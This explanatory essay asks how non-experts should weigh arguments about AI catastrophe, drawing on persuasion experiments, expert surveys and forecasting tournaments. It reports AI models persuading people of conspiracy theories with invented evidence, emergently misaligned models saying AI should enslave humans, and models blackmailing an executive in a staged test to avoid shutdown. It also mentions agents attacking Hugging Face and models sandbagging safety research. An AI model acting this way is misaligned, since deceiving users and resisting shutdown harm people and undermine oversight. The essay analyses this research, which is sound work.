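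Even the smartest people Alexander knows refuse some arguments they cannot rebut. He has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but has never met anyone who lives as though it were sound.

He also admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never learned this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A law student who commented on the essay gave an example that supports the policy. In Buck v. Bell, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, nearly everyone had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it, while the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

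### What being convinced is worth

The updating rule from the barking dog works here too, with the listener's own conviction in place of the bark:

odds after being convinced = odds before × P(convinced given true) / P(convinced given false)

"Convinced" means that the listener has followed the argument, finds it compelling and can't see a mistake. Three listeners who start out giving a claim a 5% chance might respond like this:

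| Convinced if the claim is true | Convinced if it is false | Estimate if convinced | Estimate if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |

Alexander's policy is right for the listener in the top row. The listener in the middle row is still fairly gullible, but he would make a small mistake by ignoring an argument that convinced him, and a larger one by ignoring an argument that didn't. If someone who falls for most false arguments hears the best case for a claim and is not convinced, that is a good reason to doubt it.

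It is hard to know which row one belongs in, but Alexander's example of the rival cranks suggests a test that requires no knowledge of archaeology. Suppose a reader tries ten books about the ancient world, no two of which can both be right, and nine of them convince him. At most one of the ten is true, so at least eight of the books that convinced him were false. False books of this kind therefore convince him about 90% of the time, and even if every true one would convince him too, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

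People can try the same thing with arguments about AI. A reader who finds Yudkowsky and Soares convincing, and then finds Barnett and colleagues' reply equally convincing, has fallen for at least one bad argument. One pair of arguments is a small sample, but someone who changes his mind with every essay has reason to doubt his ability to judge them.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Experiments give a rough idea of how persuasive false arguments are compared with true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a language model secretly instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the models arguing against them were usually right.

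In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Average belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two changes was small enough to be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

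One participant in a later experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after the model argued for the claim with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. Average belief in the first experiment also rose and then fell, ending about six points below where it had started. Like the young Alexander, participants tended to believe the last argument they had heard, although the researchers had also told them that the first model had misled them.

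True arguments were more likely to produce large changes in belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, enough to raise an estimate from 5% to 11%. The ratio may slightly overstate the advantage of true arguments, because people who start at 55 have more room to fall than to rise.

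Requiring accuracy made a bigger difference. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its case for the conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its case against them worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. Being convinced is therefore better evidence that a claim is true when the speaker can't get away with making things up. It still isn't proof, because the model could mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

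*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of what makes an argument persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also persuaded people more than models told to use stories or moral appeals. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

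The extra claims were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. Models seem to run short of true claims when they have to produce many. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to use fabricated information was no more convincing than one without that instruction.

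We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this study, because political opinions mostly aren't true or false. But it does show that a listener who feels overwhelmed by evidence may be reacting mainly to the quantity. Neither study tested people who had months to read both sides, so the results apply more to someone who has just watched a persuasive video on AI than to someone who has followed the debate for years. They also suggest that everyone's conviction is becoming weaker evidence, since anyone can now get a fluent, fact-filled case for any conclusion on request.

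### The car in the parking lot

Alexander ignores arguments because he can't judge them, but other people ignore them because they think they already know the answer. In a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an uncomfortably good argument for doing the latter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a driver who knows that her car is in the parking lot. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading. So when a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like hers being towed, she can conclude that his report is misleading and ignore it. By the same reasoning, she can dismiss a call from the towing company and even the sight of the empty space where she parked.

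Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The driver knew where her car was until Doug spoke. After that she no longer knew, so she couldn't use that knowledge to dismiss what he said.

Most philosophers accepted this, but Kripke pointed out that he meant a decision made in advance. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the steps of his argument. While the driver still knows where her car is, she knows that listening to contrary evidence could only cause her to lose a true belief or gain a false one. If she cares only about avoiding that, she should resolve now not to be influenced by such evidence, for instance by not taking calls. The paper accepts this conclusion for things people really know. It also distinguishes two senses of "should". In one, a sick woman should drink from the cup in front of her if it contains a cure, even if she has no idea what is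 in it. In that sense, people should ignore arguments that AI is dangerous if AI is in fact safe, but they can't use this as a reason until they have found out whether it is safe.

Harman's reply also doesn't address weak evidence. Someone with good reason to think a coin is fair might put the chance that it has two heads at one in a million. After ten heads in a row, she should raise that to about one in 1,000. She may still know that the coin is fair, but ignoring the ten heads would be dogmatic. People who dismiss each piece of weak evidence separately won't notice when the pieces add up to strong evidence.

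The usual objection to refusing to listen to an argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967 that looking at free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. But the proof assumes that people will give the evidence its proper weight. It doesn't cover someone who overreacts, such as by going from 49% to 99% confidence after talking with a machine, so Alexander can accept Good's theorem and still decline to read Velikovsky.

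Kripke's argument also requires knowledge, not just a high probability. Someone who is 95% sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe can infer only that an argument for catastrophe is probably misleading, and he may have to revise that conclusion once he hears the argument. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, says the best existing answers to the paradox let probabilities rather than knowledge govern decisions, though he considers this an overreaction.

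### Fantl's amateurs

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that people can know an argument is misleading even when they find every step compelling and can't identify the flaw. Being open-minded would require them to be willing to lose confidence in response to the argument, and Fantl thinks nobody should be willing to do that when they know the argument is misleading. He adds that it is sometimes better not to discuss such an argument at all, because someone who pretends to be open to persuasion is manipulating the other side.

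His most surprising claim is that ignorance can help. It is strange when a mathematician finds no mistake in a proof that 1 equals 2, but not when a ten-year-old finds none, because the child wouldn't notice a hidden division by zero.

Suppose an amateur and an expert each give an argument a 5% chance of being good, and neither can find a flaw in it. If the amateur spots the flaw in only 5% of bad arguments, he is hardly more likely to find no flaw in a good argument than in a bad one, so by Bayes' rule his estimate should rise to only about 5.2%. If the expert catches 90% of bad arguments, the expert's estimate should rise to 34%.

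The main objection is that people who are wrong also feel that they know. Fantl's defense applies only to people who really know, but anyone can invoke it. An amateur who knows too little to answer an argument often doesn't know that its conclusion is false, either. The ten-year-old doesn't need advanced mathematics to know that 1 isn't 2, because he can count. Nobody knows in that way that machines more capable than people will stay under control. So an amateur who can't refute the warnings because he has never studied the subject can't claim to know that they are false.

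### How a novice can choose between experts

Alexander's policy sends people who can't judge an argument to those who can. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) what a novice should do when two experts disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice could use:

- how the experts argue, including how well each answers the other's objections
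- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess expertise think of them, for instance by awarding degrees and prizes
- whether they have interests or biases that could affect their answer
- how often they have been right before

Goldman was cautious about relying on the number of experts who agree, because the agreement of followers who believe whatever a guru says adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. He thought track records could be the most useful evidence, because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding the theory behind it. People who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted.

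The main objection is that a novice needs some expertise to use the list, because he has to know which prizes mean something and whether the experts who agree reached their views independently. Later evidence has also weakened the test of how experts argue. Goldman hoped that a novice might learn something from seeing which expert always had an answer ready, but the AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study always did too, and they were most persuasive when they were least accurate.

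The list doesn't settle much about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the same prize, so a novice can't use prizes to choose between them. LeCun runs an AI company and Hinton has left one, which is a slight reason to trust Hinton more. Nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes caused by machines more capable than people, and if such a catastrophe happens, there may be no novices left to see that the prediction was right.

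### Giant underwater pyramids

Alexander had told people to leave some questions to the experts, but he was later attacked for not doing so himself. He had written about 25,000 words on ivermectin, a drug for parasites that some doctors and politicians promoted as a Covid treatment, and had concluded that it didn't work. Chris Kavanagh, an academic who studies conspiracy theorists and online gurus, criticized him for treating the question as open. Alexander replied in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*. Fideism is the view that faith shouldn't depend on reasons, and Alexander accused Kavanagh of a similar belief, that looking at the evidence is wrong even if you reach the right answer.

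Alexander begins his reply with another story about ancient history. As a teenager he read Graham Hancock, who argued that there had been a lost civilization like Atlantis and that there were pyramids under the sea. Alexander looked for the skeptics' answer, but they called believers stupid or racist and said there was no evidence. He learned to scuba dive, visited one of the sites, and saw what looked very much like pyramids. He thinks it took him about five years to stop believing the theory, partly by learning how natural processes can make rocks look artificial. He isn't angry with Hancock, but he is still furious with the skeptics for insulting him when they could have explained the rocks.

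Ivermectin also had apparent evidence in its favor. Kavanagh had said that if studies supported the drug, health authorities would have adopted it. Alexander points out that about thirty studies did support it and that several countries adopted it. Fraud, poor methods, unpublished negative results and perhaps the drug's effect on intestinal worms explained the positive studies, but someone had to find that out and say so.

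Kavanagh's side has a good argument too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gets emails from cranks every day and can't write 25,000 words in reply to each. Readers may also assume that a theory must have something to it if a serious person spends weeks refuting it. Alexander soon apologized for his tone. He then advised young people to trust experts over their own judgment as a first approximation, and to leave a puzzle unanswered for a while rather than rush to resolve it.

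The two essays are compatible, because one is mostly about listeners and the other is about people who explain things. A teenager who can't explain the pyramids may be wise to go on believing the historians, but that is no reason for historians, or anyone else with time to spare, to refuse to explain them. In the AI debate, a busy voter can reasonably decline to judge a long argument for catastrophe, but a professor whom reporters call for comment can't dismiss it just because clever arguments are often wrong.

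Alexander also doubts that "trust the experts" is easy to follow. He once wanted to know whether a severe premenstrual disorder exists only in certain cultures. Slate argued that it does and Vox argued that it doesn't, each citing about five studies and blaming sexist doctors for the opposing view.

A commenter on *On Investigating Conspiracy Theories*, a LessWrong post about the same dispute, tried to specify when deferring is safe. The commenter said it is hard to find cases in which nearly all the relevant experts spent a long time on the evidence, loudly rejected a theory, and turned out to be wrong. Journalists and governments often claim that kind of consensus when it doesn't exist. Another commenter replied that ivermectin didn't clearly qualify at first, because respectable reviews of the evidence favored it while official bodies were already dismissing it.

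### A policy that protects any belief

Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, so Alexander's policy gave him a definite answer about ancient history. It doesn't give a definite answer about AI catastrophe, because AI researchers disagree with one another. In the survey that Alexander cites, many of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. A person who can't judge the arguments and defers to the experts will therefore end up unsure, whereas many people who refuse to listen to the arguments are confident that AI is safe.

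They are relying instead on a feeling that the end of the world is too strange an idea to believe. Alexander thinks it is sensible for most people to reject beliefs that sound weird, but he notes in passing that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. What sounds weird depends on where people grew up and whom they talk to. The claim that AI could kill everyone sounds weird to much of the public, while the claim that it almost certainly won't may sound weird in parts of Anthropic.

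Refusing arguments one cannot rebut protects a high estimate of AI risk as well as a low one. A retired teacher who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance can read Yudkowsky and Soares, admit that she can't answer them, and stay at 0.1%. A safety researcher who gives it 30% can do the same with Barnett and colleagues and stay at 30%. At least one of the two is badly wrong, and neither can find out by following this policy. Whether the teacher's 0.1% was reasonable depends on how she arrived at it, and refusing to change it doesn't make it more reasonable.

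Using the policy on only one side is worse than not using it at all. Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe and hears three alarming arguments and three reassuring ones, each of which shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. If he counts them all or ignores them all, he stays at 5%. If he dismisses the alarming ones because clever people can argue for anything, but counts the reassuring ones, he ends up at about 1.5%. If he does the opposite, he ends up at about 15%. People are more likely to remember that arguments can mislead when they dislike the conclusion, so it is safer to decide which kinds of argument to ignore before hearing their conclusions.

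Some people can't use the policy at all. Regulators have to decide whether a company may release a model, and AI safety researchers have to follow long arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Alexander says society needs these people to catch basic mistakes. If they defer to one another, the listeners who defer to them are relying on an opinion nobody has checked.

Alexander's reasons also apply only to arguments, not to observations. He found that he couldn't tell good theories about ancient history from bad ones. Someone who has given up on judging theories of what superintelligent machines would want can consistently ignore the next such theory. But that doesn't justify ignoring a report that a model broke out of its test environment, because they can ask who saw it happen and whether anyone else has looked at the logs.

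## What AI researchers and forecasters conclude from the arguments

People who can't judge the arguments about AI catastrophe themselves can look at what better-qualified people concluded. AI researchers know the technology. Superforecasters may know less about AI, but they have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and few have an obvious stake in the answer. In 2022, AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind.

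### A median of 5%

In October 2023 a team led by Katja Grace emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to answer questions about the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working addresses. When the team asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5%. The mean was 16%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

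The wording of the survey's questions affected the answers more than it should have. The survey asked some researchers how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for AI causing extinction in any way, even though losing control is only one of those ways. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

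Grace and colleagues mention another study that found an even larger effect. College graduates who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect may be weaker for them. Still, the 5% median is better evidence that many researchers don't rule out extinction than that the risk is 5% rather than 1%.

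The other problem is that 85% of the researchers invited didn't reply. If all of them would have said 1%, the median for the whole field would be 1%. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that worried researchers wouldn't be more likely to take part, and AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it looked up demographic details of many people who hadn't answered. But a researcher's country or job is a poor predictor of whether they fear AI. At least one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

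Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for the survey. That is a reason to check the questions for slant, but most of them had not changed since 2016, and the team published the inconsistencies that make its results look less reliable.

Self-selection can have a much bigger effect than anything visible in this survey. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from Grace's. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. Slightly different wording and improvements in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried already.

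The fear doesn't seem to have gone away since then. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half gave at least a 10% chance. But when another survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% chose existential risk. Those answers are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which they see every week.

Many researchers may not have examined the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In Grace's survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Studying the arguments may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely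 to study them.

### Company researchers and university researchers

In Grace's survey, researchers at companies and researchers at universities both gave a median probability of 5% to extinction. If warnings of extinction were mainly advertising, company researchers should have given higher odds. Both groups also gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome when asked about the overall effects of machines that outperform people at everything. Company researchers seem slightly more hopeful, since they gave 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for university researchers.

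The survey result supports Alexander's claim that experts with no company to promote are as worried as those with one, though the typical academic is much less worried than Geoffrey Hinton. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, because the survey's "industry" group includes researchers from all kinds of companies.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone interviewed from the leading labs reported regular discussions about AI speeding up its own improvement by doing AI research. One said that their company's leaders raised worries about this themselves and encouraged employees to think about them. Academics, by contrast, had often given the idea little thought. One interviewee said that people in universities felt they couldn't talk about it without risking their funding.

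A lab employee who talks about runaway AI may be repeating what his bosses like to hear, but a professor who dismisses it may also be protecting a grant. Anyone who discounts only the employee's view assumes that academics have no such incentives.

### Four months of argument

To improve on surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI, estimated the chances of various disasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates that both groups could accept.

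The participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams and revised them. They had to write down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant events it rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

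| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The teams recorded the arguments on each side. Some forecasters said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that the system might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it would only need to succeed once.

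Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain most of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI could cheaply replace human labor by 2070. The experts' median was 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. Without that assumption, the same experts had given a median of 2% for extinction from AI, and the same superforecasters 0.225%.

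Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think the participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence for this, they found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

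There are also more mundane explanations. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said that they had run out of energy by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

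The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. A prize for predicting the group's opinion can reward familiarity with the group as well as good judgment.

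### Eighty hours on one question

Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were all experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

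In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarize each other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

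The skeptics multiplied their odds by 1.2, but they would have had to multiply them by about 330 to reach the worried group's original estimate. The worried group's change was larger, but the discussion caused only part of it. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

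The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. Open Philanthropy funded this project too, and its staff helped find the worried participants. As a funder of AI safety work, it would presumably have preferred the skeptics to become alarmed, so its funding is no reason to doubt the finding that they remained skeptical.

The 0.12% figure also covers only extinction, or a collapse that leaves the human population tiny or desperately poor for a million years. It excludes a future in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost control to AI, which Grace's question about disempowerment would include.

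The two groups agreed on more than those estimates suggest. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the worried group gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the worried group gave 40%.

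The worried group and the skeptics disagreed mostly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics also thought that AI systems were less likely to develop deadly goals, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

Part of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group compared AI to the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future.

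A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defended the worried group's longer arguments. The reader said skeptics can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, which takes longer. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

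The participants spent much of their time looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR or a similar evaluator finding that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would be more worried if this happened, and the other group less worried if it didn't. But for a typical pair from opposite sides, learning whether it happened would be expected to narrow the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The project ended three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its figures can't show how the skeptics would react to a real incident.

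Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer changing their mind would suggest surprising new evidence. This reliance on peers also means that the 11 opinions on each side are not fully independent, and a group whose members are all waiting for one another may be slow to change its view.

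### The gold medal that came early

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI, and the forecasters had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
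| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which overstates the evidence for the experts because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Still, someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now trust the experts more.

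Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters had, and there they were closer to the truth.

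Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. So the superforecasters' habit of expecting the future to resemble the past is sensible for most questions, even though it hurt their forecasts about AI. It may or may not work for extinction, which is a different question from how well a model will do on a mathematics test. None of these results tests the five steps that follow the one about capability in Carlsmith's argument.

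The institute also found that the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe as the less accurate ones. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. More questions will have answers in 2030, but even forecasters who are clearly more accurate by then might be wrong about the rest of the century.

### What it means that superforecasters weren't persuaded

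These projects are some of the best evidence for distrusting the warnings. The skeptics weren't defending an AI company or a career built on AI being safe. They spent about two working weeks on the case for worrying, heard it from people who believed it, and barely changed their minds. One reader who commented on the collaboration thought this was an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He added that the worried group had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they may be some of the most important people in history.

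The skeptics' rejection of an argument for catastrophe is weaker evidence against it if they would probably have rejected a good argument too. Suppose they reject 98% of bad arguments for catastrophe and half of the good ones. A listener who gives an argument a 5% chance of being good should lower that to 2.6% on learning that they rejected it. If they instead reject 90% of the good ones, because they distrust any long argument about the future, he should lower it only to 4.6%. The skeptics' general doubts about such arguments and the low odds that superforecasters gave to the gold medal suggest that the second figure is closer.

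The worried group's persistence is weak evidence for the same reason. People who had already accepted the argument, and whose friends had too, would probably still accept it after 31 hours with skeptics, whether or not it was sound.

Critics who cite the superforecasters against the warnings should also accept the superforecasters' numbers. Their 0.38% chance of extinction is about 1 in 260, far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. With eight billion people alive, that is about 30 million expected deaths. The estimate also doesn't come from anyone at an AI company. One participant in the skeptical group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

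## Which AI risk claims can be checked without trusting the source

People who warn about AI make many small claims about what a model did in a test or how well it can hack, and listeners can check some of these without deciding whom to trust. But nobody can look up whether the AI experts' estimate of 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that his brake pads are two millimeters thick. The driver can measure them himself. If the mechanic says a part under the car has a crack, the driver can pay another garage to look for it. If he says the pads will wear through by March, the driver can wait and see. If he says the old brake fluid was black but he has already poured it away, the driver has to take his word for it. If he says the driver will sooner or later have a serious accident on these brakes, the driver has only the mechanic's reasoning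 to go on, and if he replaces the brakes he will never find out whether it was right.

Claims about AI divide in the same way:

| Who or what can check it | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Do strangers get the same result from public materials? | An AI system found a valid proof of this theorem. This published model blackmails people in a staged scenario. |
| Outsiders with access | Did people outside the company see the evidence, and did they choose what to look at? | Mythos Preview is far better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. AI helps novices do laboratory work. |
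| Only the developer | Could anyone contradict the company if it was wrong? | Our model quietly does worse work on safety research. |
| Time | Is there a date, and a result that would count as a miss? | AI will write 90% of code within six months. |
| Nobody, because it rests on argument | Would the argument fail if the facts were different? | Superhuman AI would kill everyone. People will always be able to switch it off. |

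A single warning can contain claims that have to be checked in different ways. Jacob Coxon said that models detect when someone is testing them, that executives are more frightened in private, and that competition will push the labs into cutting corners. Outsiders can test the first claim, only insiders can say what executives tell each other, and the prediction about competition can be checked later against what the labs do. Confirming the first claim provides almost no evidence for the second.

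### Proofs and blackmail that anyone can repeat

AI companies say their systems can do original mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A skeptic can run the checker himself and confirm that the theorem in the file is the one OpenAI announced, without trusting OpenAI or understanding the proof.

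Checking a proof doesn't show how it was found. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow and said that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem is true whoever is right, but a valid proof doesn't settle whether AI can do this without human ideas, because that claim is about what happened inside the company.

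Outsiders can also repeat some experiments on misbehavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The trained model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect went away when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. Betley and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in open-weight models small enough to train on a single graphics card, so outsiders can check the result without relying on OpenAI or Anthropic.

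In the best-known staged scenario, from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic ran the scenario on models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, did so in 79%. Anthropic published the code, so someone who suspects the company of inventing its results can run the scenario on DeepSeek-R1, which Anthropic cannot alter.

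If he gets the same result, he knows that the behavior occurs in the staged scenario, but not that it would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and said it had seen nothing like this from models working for real customers. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of such situations, but a comparable situation comes up in only one in 10 million conversations. A billion conversations would then produce about 80 attempts. A user who worried about an 80% chance of blackmail would be badly mistaken, and so would anyone who said it happens only in tests. The most important number here is how often such situations come up in ordinary use, which an experiment on a staged scenario can't measure.

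The product people use may also differ from the model researchers test. Anthropic once ran its own tests on OpenAI's public models and cautioned that many of the findings wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters.

### Half of a claim about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Few outsiders could try the model at the time. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who complained about the limited access and suspected the announcement was overhyped.

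The research group Epoch AI looked at the two skills separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined scores from about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the people who had said the two models were equally good had used scores from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and they were right about that version.

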